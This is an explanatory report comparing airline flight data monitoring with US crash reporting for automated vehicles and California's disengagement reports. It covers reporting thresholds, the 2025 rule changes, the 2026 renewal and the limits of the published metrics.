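# Fleet Telemetry and Crash Reporting for Automated Vehicles, Compared with Airline Flight Data Monitoring

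## What is flight data monitoring, and why compare automated vehicles with it?

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of recorded data from all of an airline's flights to find risks before they lead to an accident. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software compares each flight with limits the airline has set in advance, such as limits on speed during the final approach, and flags every time a value crosses one, whether or not anything went wrong. Automated vehicles such as driverless taxis also record their own driving, and their makers intend them to operate only under stated conditions. The 2021 Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes. Automated vehicles are closer to the situation of an airliner than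 any other AI system in wide public use, so they are a natural case for asking whether aviation's method carries over.

*Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), an article in the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's journal, *Flight Safety Digest*, traces the practice to British Airways and TAP Air Portugal in the early 1960s. It spread slowly. About 25 airlines had some form of it in 1993, and about 70 had full programmes by September 2002. American airlines adopted it late. *Efforts to Implement Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, says that some of them had only recently begun to analyse uneventful flights.

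Since January 2005, a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has required operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms to have a flight data monitoring programme. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, an entry in an online safety library, reproduces the accompanying rule that the programme must be non-punitive. Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) explains that the requirement now also covers aeroplanes above 15,000 kilograms with more than 19 seats, if their first certificate of airworthiness dates from 2027 or later. In the United States, the programmes are voluntary under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a circular that the agency still lists as active.

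### From recording to correction

An airliner's sensors feed a data acquisition unit, which sends one stream of data to the crash-protected flight recorder and a second, often fuller stream to a quick access recorder. The law requires the crash-protected recorder for accident investigations. The quick access recorder makes the data easy to retrieve through a removable memory card or a wireless link. Some quick access recorders can store more than 2,000 parameters, which are measured variables such as airspeed, pitch angle or flap position. Most parameters are normally recorded once a second.

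The airline then has to get the data off the aircraft. When the FAA wrote its circular, maintenance staff typically collected the cards every 3 to 20 days. Newer aircraft transmit the data automatically near the gate. A delay can postpone the structural inspection that a hard landing may require, and it gives crews time to forget the circumstances.

On the ground, software converts the raw data into knots, feet and degrees and runs them through a set of tests. A few tests are simple maximum values. *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), a circular from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), says most are composites, which apply only in a certain phase of flight, with the aircraft in a certain configuration or at a certain weight. Airlines can also grade a limit by severity. In the FAA's example, the airline counts every bank angle above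 45 degrees for its trend figures, while an angle of 60 degrees may lead it to contact the crew or investigate further.

An analyst must next decide whether a flagged event is real. An accelerometer occasionally sticks and reads too high, for example 1.3 g on an aircraft at rest, where the true value is 1.0 g. A filter in the data path can also remove the peak from a landing that really was heavy. Even correct data can mislead. An aircraft that sidesteps to a parallel runway will register a large deviation from the first runway's radio beam, although nothing is wrong. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department advises airlines to mark false events as invalid but keep them, because they help refine the software. The FAA warns that validation tends to take much longer than airlines expect.

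Valid events go into a database, where analysts look for trends. They need rates, such as heavy landings per 1,000 landings or turbulence encounters per 1,000 hours, so the airline must also log how many flights it flew and how many of those it analysed. In the FAA's experience, aggregate figures are more useful than the details of any single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. But if an airline changes the definition of an event partway through a series, figures that mix the old and new definitions are much less useful for tracking trends.

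The last step is to change something and check that the change worked. The Hong Kong guide describes an airline that reviewed its go-arounds (landings that the crew breaks off to climb away and try again). In one, the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to the next round of simulator checks, where instructors saw how easily a crew forgot the gear if the pilot who was not flying missed the "positive climb" call.

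Recorded data often show where a problem occurs but not why. NBAA, the US association for business aviation, describes an operator that found twelve flights in twelve months on which crews had extended the flaps above 20,000 feet. Ten involved the same Central American airport. A captain explained the pattern through the programme's gatekeeper, the trusted person who may link data to a crew. The company had been loading extra fuel to avoid refuelling there, controllers routinely slowed the arriving aircraft, and crews extended the flaps to increase their margin above stall speed. The company cut the extra fuel, and the events became much rarer.

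### Exceedances and routine measurements

An exceedance is a moment when a recorded value crosses a preset limit. A routine measurement is a value that the software takes from every flight at a defined point, such as the vertical acceleration at touchdown or the highest speed on final approach, whether or not it is near a limit. Airlines use exceedances to find abnormal flights and routine measurements to establish what normal flying looks like. Routine measurements can also show that values are drifting before the drift produces many exceedances.

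A made-up example shows the size of the advantage. Suppose the highest descent rate on approach to an airport averages 700 feet per minute, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 100, and the limit is 1,000. About 1.3 flights in 1,000 will exceed it. If a new arrival procedure raises the average to 750, the exceedance rate rises nearly fivefold, to about 6 in 1,000, but the airline should still expect fewer than one exceedance in the next 100 landings and could easily see none. The average of those same 100 landings has a standard error of only 10 feet per minute, so a shift of 50 would be easy to detect.

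Monitoring limits can also distort how crews fly. CASA cautions that crews may start flying to avoid triggering the software instead of following standard procedures. It recommends a buffer between the procedure and the trigger so that the software doesn't flag small deviations.

### One unstable approach, and many on one runway

To land safely, an aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and in landing configuration well before it reaches the runway. The most widely cited criteria come from the Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach*. The aircraft must meet all of them by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew is flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in visual conditions. Its speed must be between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above that, and it must not descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute unless the crew has briefed for a steeper approach. If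 the aircraft fails any criterion at or below the applicable height, the crew must go around at once.

Take an invented flight in cloud, with a reference speed of 140 knots.

| Value at 1,000 feet | Limit | This flight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 140 to 160 knots | 168 knots |
| Descent rate | at most 1,000 feet per minute | 1,300 feet per minute |

A normal three-degree approach at a ground speed of 140 knots descends at about 740 feet per minute, which would give this crew about 80 seconds before reaching the ground, but they have about 46. The software flags the excess speed and the excess descent rate as separate exceedances, so an airline that wants to know how many approaches were unstable has to count flights rather than exceedances.

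Most crews who fly an unstable approach land anyway. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 percent of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). In 100,000 approaches, that makes 4,000 unstable ones, of which roughly 120 end in a go-around and 3,880 continue. Almost all of the 3,880 must end without damage, because airline accidents are so rare. Yet when a Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, it judged an unstable approach to be a causal factor in 66 percent of them. The 4 percent and 66 percent figures come from different periods and use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would give a falsely precise result, but the gap between them is large enough to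 make unstable approaches worth counting.

Suppose that one runway produces 90 unstable approaches in 1,200 landings. At the general rate of 4 percent, the airline would expect 48, with chance variation of about 7 either way, so the excess is very unlikely to be luck. The analyst first validates the events and then breaks them down by aircraft type, season and weather. In data from corporate jets, the Flight Safety Foundation found unstable approaches 20 times more likely in visual conditions than in instrument conditions, so a runway with mostly clear skies might have a high rate for reasons unrelated to its layout. If the excess remains after these breakdowns, the airline uses the routine measurements to find where on the approach aircraft become too high or too fast, and asks some of the crews why.

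At El Paso's runway 22, the explanation is the short distance between the start of the final approach and the runway. Airlines warn pilots about such places in the printed airport briefing, and NBAA describes an automatic alert that reaches the cockpit as the aircraft comes within range. When the cause is outside the airline's control, such as how controllers direct traffic, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department expects the airline to report the cluster of approaches to the authority, even though no single approach would have been reportable.

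Afterwards the airline tracks the rate, which also needs careful interpretation. Among the corporate operators in the Flight Safety Foundation's programme, unstable approaches rose 19 percent, from 3.2 percent of flights in 2009 to 3.8 percent in 2010. But 3.8 percent was also the five-year average, so the rise seems to reflect a good 2009 more than a bad 2010.

### Occurrence reporting

Aviation also has an older system, occurrence reporting, which starts only after a defined event, such as an engine failure, a heavy landing or a crash. Somebody has to notice the event and write it down, and the system leaves out every flight without a reportable event.

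One of NBAA's cases shows that a conscientious pilot in a company with good reporting rules can fail to report an event because he does not know it happened. A business operator's software flagged nine approaches in four months on which the aircraft was well below the glidepath when less than 200 feet above the ground. The company required its pilots to file a form whenever they thought they had triggered an event, but it had received none for these nine. One pilot, with 38 years' experience and over 14,000 flying hours, had been at the controls on seven of them and remembered nothing unusual. A few days later he worked out the cause. In clear weather he switched at about 500 feet from the electronic glidepath to the guidance lights beside the runway, and the two do not coincide at his home airport. He and the gatekeeper agreed that the aircraft had never been unsafe, and that following the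 electronic path to touchdown was the better technique. NBAA is a trade association and picks its success stories, so the case is not evidence of how often monitoring helps.

Safety reports can include context that no recorder captures, such as what the crew was dealing with at the time. Kaya's *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* used 195 reports from a single airline to study how variations in tasks such as speed control combine on an approach. Reports cannot show what share of approaches are unstable, because nobody files one about a stable approach. Airlines therefore run both systems and check each against the other. A serious exceedance that no crew reported points to a gap in reporting. If a crew clearly reports an event but the software flags no exceedance, the software or the data may be at fault.

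### Automated vehicles

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but a human must supervise it at all times. A system at Level 3 or above performs the whole driving task while engaged and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state unaided, within its permitted conditions. A Level 5 system would have no such conditions.

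Those conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, area, speeds, weather and times of day the makers designed the system for. A driverless taxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, up to a certain speed and outside heavy snow. As with the operating limits in an aircraft's flight manual, a company can state the ODD beforehand and check afterwards whether a vehicle stayed inside it.

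The counterpart of the quick access recorder is telemetry, the data that a vehicle records about itself and its surroundings and sends to its maker or operator. Miles driven usually replace the number of flights as the measure of exposure, the amount of activity by which one divides events to get a rate. A company that reports 20 crashes over 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one that reports 12 over 2 million, at 2 crashes per million miles against 6. Miles also vary more than landings do. For example, a mile at night among pedestrians carries different risks from a mile on an empty motorway.

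The comparison with aviation thus depends on the testable claim that automated vehicle fleets have, or could have, the four features that make flight data monitoring work. One is continuous recording. The nine low approaches were found because the recorder ran on every flight and somebody examined the data. A vehicle company that kept only the seconds around a collision would only improve its crash reports.

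The second feature is agreed limits. The core events are fairly standard across airlines, although each airline sets its own values, and they are based on flight manuals and operating procedures that pilots already follow. Street driving has speed limits and traffic law, but it is an open question whether it has anything as usable as 1,000 feet per minute at 1,000 feet. The third feature is a known number of flights, which is easy for an airline to count. Vehicle companies also know their own mileage, but outsiders may not be able to get it in enough detail to match it with the crashes.

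The fourth is a way to make sure that findings lead to corrections. In aviation, a named manager must act on what the analysts find, the FAA can withdraw its approval from an airline that ignores an adverse trend, and the Hong Kong regulator warns that an airline may be liable for a problem that its own unexamined data would have revealed. Vehicle companies have one advantage, since a software update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. But an update also makes trends harder to interpret, because the software may drive differently afterwards, and miles driven before and after the update may not be comparable. A vehicle company that monitors its fleet is also assessing its own product, whereas an airline's monitoring team includes representatives of the pilots whose flying it examines.

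## Which crashes must companies report to the US government?

Federal law allows NHTSA to order anyone to file reports. Since June 2021, the agency has used this power, through its Standing General Order, to collect information from a list of companies about crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. In aviation, this would be called occurrence reporting, because companies have to report only after a crash.

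NHTSA wants the reports so it can find safety defects and get them fixed. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in 2026 to justify renewing the order, the agency explains that its existing early-warning system for manufacturers was of little use for this. Manufacturers file early-warning reports only once a quarter, and the reports include a death only if someone has claimed that a defect was involved. They don't show which vehicles had automation, and companies that operate driverless vehicles without making them don't have to file any.

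### Who has to report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named on an attached list and served with a copy. The first list had 108 companies, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), a post on the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech. NHTSA counted 106 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its May 2026 notice about the renewal. They include car makers such as Ford and General Motors, the parts supplier Bosch, the chip maker Nvidia, the self-driving truck company Aurora and the shuttle operator Beep. Apple and the robotaxi company Cruise were on the 2021 and 2023 lists but are no longer listed. A start-up that begins testing does not have to report crashes until NHTSA adds it to the list, and the agency expects to add about four companies a year.

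Owners, drivers and dealers have no duties under the order. If a privately owned car crashes with its Level 2 system on, the manufacturer must report it, although it may have no data from the car. For automated driving systems, the company operating the vehicle also has a duty to report. The maker, software developer and operator of a single driverless van can therefore all be on the list. Since 2025 only one of them needs to report a crash, unless another has materially different information.

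### Crash, engagement and notice

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the automated vehicle counts as involved because its braking contributed to the impact.

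The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers just over half a mile in 30 seconds. NHTSA says the window is this long because handing over control takes time and drivers may be confused about whether the system is on. With no such window, a company could classify a crash as human driving because the system switched off a second before the impact. Since 2023, a failed attempt to switch the system on has also counted as engagement. The window also covers some crashes in which automation played no part, such as when a driver turns the system off at a motorway exit and hits a car at the lights 25 seconds later. NHTSA can set those reports aside after reading them, but with a shorter window it might never receive reports of some relevant crashes.

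The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, such as the vehicle's own telemetry, a customer complaint, a news article or a lawsuit. The company may not wait to verify the facts. The one exception is that a company need not report a crash it knows about only from another company's report under the order, if it has nothing materially different to add.

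This definition is broad, but it does not require a company to look for crashes. On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions that makers of Level 2 cars with limited telemetry may learn of a crash late or not at all. If an owner complains that an air bag went off but does not mention that the driver assistance was on, the crash may never enter the data, without anyone having broken the rules. A company with good telemetry can therefore file more reports than a competitor whose cars crash just as often. After the first report, a company must pass on certain new information it receives, but it does not have to look for any.

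### The five-day and monthly reports

Companies must report serious crashes within five calendar days of receiving notice of them. A crash qualifies if it kills anyone, sends anyone to hospital or sets off an air bag in any vehicle, or if any vehicle involved hits a vulnerable road user. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If the subject vehicle (the one the company is responsible for) has an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies when any vehicle in the crash needs a tow.

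Reports of less serious crashes are due on the 15th of the following month, and are required only for automated driving systems. The company must report a crash if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or an object. The rule mainly leaves out minor crashes in which another driver hits the automated vehicle. Level 2 cars have no monthly reporting requirement, so a Level 2 crash appears in the data only if it meets one of the criteria for serious crashes.

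An injury triggers a report only if the injured person is transported to a hospital. If a passenger hurts her neck in a collision but goes home on her own, that injury alone does not require a report. If she later turns out to be badly hurt, the company's duty to report depends on whether it learns of the injury and whether she went to a hospital because of the crash.

When a company receives materially new information about a crash it covered in a five-day report, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. This applies only if the information concerns one of nine fields on the form, such as the highest alleged severity or the narrative (the free-text account of the crash). Companies do not have to update monthly reports.

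Four invented crashes show where these rules draw the line.

| Crash | Report due? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| A driver using a Level 2 system drifts into a motorway barrier. No air bag goes off and the driver is unhurt, but the car has $9,000 of damage and leaves on a tow truck. | No | A tow-away counts only for an automated driving system. |
| A van rolls into a driverless taxi at a red light and does $600 of damage. Nobody needs treatment. | No | The damage is below $1,000, and the taxi did not strike anything. |
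| On 3 March a driverless taxi scrapes a signpost while pulling over, which does $200 of damage. | Yes, by 15 April | The taxi was the only vehicle in the crash, so the $1,000 threshold does not apply. |
| A driver turns off a Level 2 system and knocks down a cyclist 20 seconds later. The cyclist rides home. On 14 April, six weeks afterwards, a lawyer's letter tells the manufacturer about the crash and alleges that the system had just been on. | Yes, by 19 April | The system was on within the 30-second window, the car struck a vulnerable road user, and the letter is notice. |

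NHTSA thus hears about a $200 scrape but not about a $9,000 collision with a barrier. NHTSA says it asks more of automated driving systems because their software does all the driving, while a Level 2 car has a human who is supposed to supervise. But the agency also looks for inattentive supervision. Its original order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), explained that a driver's overreliance on the system may be a foreseeable misuse, and so may point to a defect in the product. A car that drifts into a barrier with its driver assistance on is a plausible example, and NHTSA now depends on the owner or a journalist to report it.

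### Confidential items and penalties

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, without personal details such as the exact day of the crash. A company may ask it to withhold up to three other items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD) at the time, and the narrative. The company must justify each request and, in the narrative, bracket the words it wants to protect. NHTSA withholds the item until its chief counsel decides. It does not share the withheld text with state governments either.

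NHTSA argues that it can publish everything except the three confidential items because police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information. Outsiders would struggle to find those three items anywhere else. Without the software version, an analyst can't tell whether crashes became rarer after an update. The ODD answer is the only item on the form that bears directly on whether a vehicle kept to its stated conditions. NHTSA receives all three items, so confidentiality limits public scrutiny more than it limits the agency.

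A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty, which can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. The most it could owe for a series of related violations is $139,356,994. At the full rate, a report filed 60 days late could cost about $1.7 million, and a company with 100 missing reports would reach the maximum in 50 days. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to force the company to respond.

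### How the order changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The August 2021 amendment moved the reports to an online portal but did not substantially change the reporting duties, as Inside Global Tech noted. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect in May 2023, and the current version made larger changes.

| | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
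|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, if involved at all | 1 day, if involved at all | 5 days, if a vehicle strikes one |
| Air bag only | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems, no report for Level 2 |
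| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the $1,000 threshold and its exceptions |
| Several listed companies, one crash | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Month with nothing to report | Nil report | Nil report | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline was burdensome, brought NHTSA no real benefit and led to inaccurate reports. The agency came to agree that the deadline was burdensome. It wrote in its supporting statements that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. For particularly noteworthy crashes, most companies immediately contacted the agency directly. This is a good argument for the longer deadline as long as companies keep contacting the agency this way, which the order does not require.

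The case against duplicate reports is stronger. When a developer and an operator both reported the same crash, the second report rarely helped investigators and sometimes caused confusion until somebody realised both described the same event. Duplicates also inflated the totals for anyone who counted reports instead of crashes.

Nil reports were less clearly a waste. Under the older versions, a company with no crashes had to confirm this every month, and a false confirmation exposed it to penalties. Now a month without reports could mean that the company had no crashes, that it did not hear of one, or that it failed to file. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints to see whether any are missing. This check probably works better for crashes that make the local news than for minor ones, such as a scraped signpost.

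The narrower rule on vulnerable road users has received less attention than the new deadlines, but it removes a whole type of event from one-day reporting. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, a driverless taxi brakes hard, and the car behind hits the taxi. Nobody goes to hospital, no air bag goes off and no vehicle needs a tow. Until 2025, the company had to report this crash within one day because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. Now it must report the crash only if the damage exceeds $1,000, and then in a monthly report. If the taxi were a Level 2 car, the company would not have to report the crash at all, whatever the repair cost.

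NHTSA also changed the reasoning at the front of the order. In 2021 and 2023, it wrote that vehicle safety law is preventive and that the search for defects should not wait for injuries or deaths. In 2025, it dropped that passage and wrote about keeping the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens.

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and costs about $250 in staff time. It estimates the industry's yearly total at 19,208 hours, or about $2.4 million, down from 31,319 hours under the earlier version. The average company saves roughly 110 hours a year, though part of that drop reflects better estimates and more practised staff rather than lighter duties. These costs are small for a car maker, but the estimates may leave out some of the cost of keeping people on call.

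### NHTSA's estimates for a year of reports

For the renewal, NHTSA estimated how many reports it will receive in a year.

| Type of report | Estimated number per year |
|---|---|
| Level 2, initial five-day reports | 3,704 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 |
| Automated driving systems, initial five-day reports | 2,810 |
| Automated driving systems, monthly reports | 2,615 |
| Automated driving systems, updates | 112 |
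| Total | 9,574 |

The two kinds of initial report for automated driving systems add up to 5,425 crashes. NHTSA forecast all of these figures to calculate paperwork, and its Level 2 figure allows for wider use of the technology. The agency called the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate in March 2026, but by May it found the figure consistent with the reports it was receiving.

The higher crash count for automated driving systems in the table does not show that they are more dangerous, because companies must report minor collisions involving these systems but not those involving Level 2 cars. Even the five-day figures are not comparable. Level 2 systems are on millions of privately owned cars, many of which send their makers little data, while an automated driving system usually records a crash in detail. NHTSA expects updates to 9 percent of the Level 2 reports and 4 percent of the five-day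 reports for automated driving systems.

### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it collects information from the public. NHTSA invited comments on renewing this approval in March 2026 and received fourteen, four of them from the same person. Most supported keeping the order but disagreed about how to change it.

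Some commenters wanted the order to require less. One proposed dropping Level 2 systems, but NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of car makers, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. The agency replied that companies can file early to avoid filing on a weekend and add details in a later update.

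Other proposals would have added total mileage, near misses, more detailed ODD categories, and data on traffic signals and congestion at the scene to the reports. NHTSA responded to most of these that they would increase the reporting burden, and that it can request such details when it follows up on a particular crash. Robo Shepherd and The Box Commons, among others, wanted the reports to be independently verified. The agency objected that verification would delay the reports, and that it accepts unverified allegations so that it can hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh.

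NHTSA designed the new threshold for minor crashes to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one, because in its experience these crashes rarely lead to anything it can act on. It concedes that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, but replies that it will still hear about the more severe cases. That is true of any single crash, but it overlooks patterns. If a fleet's vehicles often stop in awkward places and other drivers keep hitting them at low speed, each collision may cause only $700 in damage and none will be reportable. An airline's analysts would look for this kind of cluster.

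NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It thought the balance between information and burden was about right. Most of the proposals would also have changed the order's scope, which NHTSA did not want to do as part of a renewal.

OMB first approved the collection on 30 June 2021, for six months, as NHTSA (2021) recorded when it sought an extension that December. The approval of 6 March 2023 was for three years and so would have ended in March 2026. In its March 2026 notice, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA proposed to extend a "currently approved" collection. In May it asked for the reinstatement of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. If so, a company facing a penalty for a report missing from that period might use the lapse as a defence, because under the Act nobody has to answer a federal request for information that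 lacks a valid OMB number. NHTSA has continued to treat the order as in force, however, and its public files include reports up to 15 May 2026.

In late May 2026 NHTSA was submitting the request to OMB for approval, and the public had another 30 days to comment. NHTSA was also planning a regulation to make the reporting duties permanent but had not published a proposal. Unlike the order, a regulation would not need renewing every three years, and it could cover any company that meets a definition instead of only those on a list. The agency has told commenters that they may be able to argue about the order's scope when it proposes a rule, and it intends to reconsider the 30-second window during the rulemaking.

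### Miles driven and near misses

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the public data alone. NHTSA defends this by describing the order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for like-for-like comparisons between companies. The defence is reasonable when the aim is to find defects, because investigators don't need the fleet's mileage to see that something is wrong if a vehicle drags a pedestrian or drives into a parked fire engine.

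NHTSA needs mileage data to detect a problem that shows up only as a change in how often crashes happen. If a company's monthly crash reports rise from 20 to 30, its software may have got worse, or its fleet may have grown by half. A monthly mileage total would not settle everything, but it would help NHTSA tell these apart without opening an inquiry. Providing that total would take companies far less work than the crash reports they already write.

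The order also excludes every event without an impact. A company does not have to report a driverless taxi that brakes so late it stops a foot from a cyclist, or one that runs a red light through an empty junction. Under an equivalent rule in aviation, the nine low approaches that one business operator found in its flight data would have gone unreported, because the aircraft landed safely each time.

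NHTSA's objection that reporting near misses would add to the burden is more convincing than its objection to reporting mileage. A crash is fairly easy to recognise, but companies could not count near misses consistently without a shared definition based on distance, speed or braking force. If each company chose its own definition, the one with the most sensitive software would look the most dangerous. The order reserves NHTSA's right to consider incidents without a crash and to open investigations because of them, but the agency has to learn of those incidents in some other way.

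## What did California's disengagement reports measure, and why did the state replace them?

California's disengagement reports covered the miles each company drove and events that ended without a crash, both of which the federal crash order leaves out. From 2014, every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on the state's public roads had to file one each year with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when automated mode ends during a test, either because the system fails or because the test driver decides to end it. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank companies, although the DMV said it had not designed them for that, and the companies complained that the figures meant little. In April 2026 the state replaced the disengagement reports with several narrower ones, one of which is close to an airline's count of exceedances.

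### What counted, and who had to report

The Robot Report, a trade publication, says a disengagement occurred when someone detected a failure of the technology or when the test driver took immediate control. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) lists technology failures and safety concerns as the reasons for taking control. On that reading, a driver who grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a truck has a disengagement to report, but one who takes it to park at the end of a shift does not.

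Many takeovers fall between these two. A driver may take over near a cyclist although the car would probably have given way. Whether that was a safety concern is a matter of opinion, so each company had to decide for itself what to count. The California DMV has also described the reporting duty in two ways. Its press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) refers to drivers taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, states that companies had to report any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the second description would report far more events than one that followed the first.

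Each report covered the twelve months to 30 November. It gave the number of disengagements, where and in what conditions they happened, and the total miles driven in automated mode. It excluded testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3. Filing was mandatory, and when Pegasus Technology Holdings submitted no report for 2023, the DMV said it was suspending the company's permit. At that time 38 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, and six of them could also test without one.

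California issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and it required disengagement reports only for testing. Deployment includes carrying passengers or goods for a fee, so once a company started to charge for driverless rides, those miles no longer appeared in the disengagement reports. Companies that tested without a driver still had to report, so the absence of a test driver was not the reason for the exclusion.

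A state bill in the 2023–2024 session would have required disengagement reports for both testing and deployment from July 2025, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. The DMV still listed deployment as exempt in February 2026, so the requirement evidently did not take effect.

### The companies' figures

People usually divided a company's miles by its disengagements. *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (Robohub, 2019) discusses reports in which Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise in the year to November 2020, when 29 companies had reports.

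The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in California. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, compiled the figures for Waymo and two smaller robotaxi developers, Zoox and Nuro.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
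| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These figures don't measure safety directly. If they did, Waymo's technology would have become about a third worse between 2020 and 2025, and Zoox's would be three times as good as Waymo's. By 2025 Waymo had a commercial service whose miles the reports left out, so its test fleet may have done more of the difficult work, such as trying out new areas. Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements, a number that chance could produce from an underlying rate anywhere between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. That whole range is well above Waymo's figure, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two companies, but it could explain a large change in Zoox's figure from one year to the next.

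Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figure to question a robotaxi that Uber, Lucid and Nuro planned to launch in San Francisco. Nuro's and Zoox's figures differ by a factor of more than 90. Differences in technology may well explain part of the gap, but the reports don't show how much.

The statewide mileage is also hard to interpret. It fell from more than 9 million test miles to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, including 552,895 driverless miles, and then rose above 9 million again. A fall could mean that companies drove less, or that they had moved vehicles from testing into paid service.

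### Two fleets with the same software

An invented example shows how far the figures can differ. Companies A and B each test identical software for 100,000 miles. The driver has to correct a software mistake once every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 2,000 miles in the city centre. Company A drives 80 percent of its miles in the suburbs, and Company B drives 80 percent of its miles in the centre.

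The companies also train their drivers differently. A's drivers wait until they are fairly sure something is wrong, so they make one unnecessary takeover for every two necessary ones. B's drivers take over whenever they have a doubt, and make three unnecessary takeovers for every necessary one. Finally, A interprets "safety concern" to mean that the car would otherwise have crashed or broken the law, and leaves the unnecessary takeovers out of its report, while B reports every takeover.

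| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary takeovers, suburbs | 8 | 2 |
| Necessary takeovers, city centre | 10 | 40 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9 | 126 |
| Disengagements reported | 18 | 168 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,556 | 595 |

A and B's software is equally safe on any given street, yet A's figure is more than nine times as good. Routes alone would make it 2.3 times as good. Adding the drivers' habits raises the ratio to 6.2, and A's narrower reading of the rule accounts for the remainder. If A's software made twice as many mistakes on every road, A would still report 2,778 miles per disengagement and look nearly five times better than B.

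### The companies' objections and the case for the reports

The companies had criticised the reports for years. Claims Journal (2020) noted that the companies questioned the value of the data. When the DMV later asked for comments on new rules, the industry argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and that reporting routine deactivations took a lot of work and could exaggerate the problems.

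The reports also created a bad incentive, because a company could improve its figure by testing on easier roads. It could also ask its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Airlines have a similar problem when crews fly to avoid triggering the monitoring software. But an airline analyses its exceedances internally, under rules meant to protect its crews, while California published disengagements under each company's name.

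There was still a good case for keeping the reports. They were public, annual and mandatory for any company testing in California. As Claims Journal pointed out, they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. They counted events short of a crash, which happen often enough to be informative before anyone gets hurt, and they included the miles driven.

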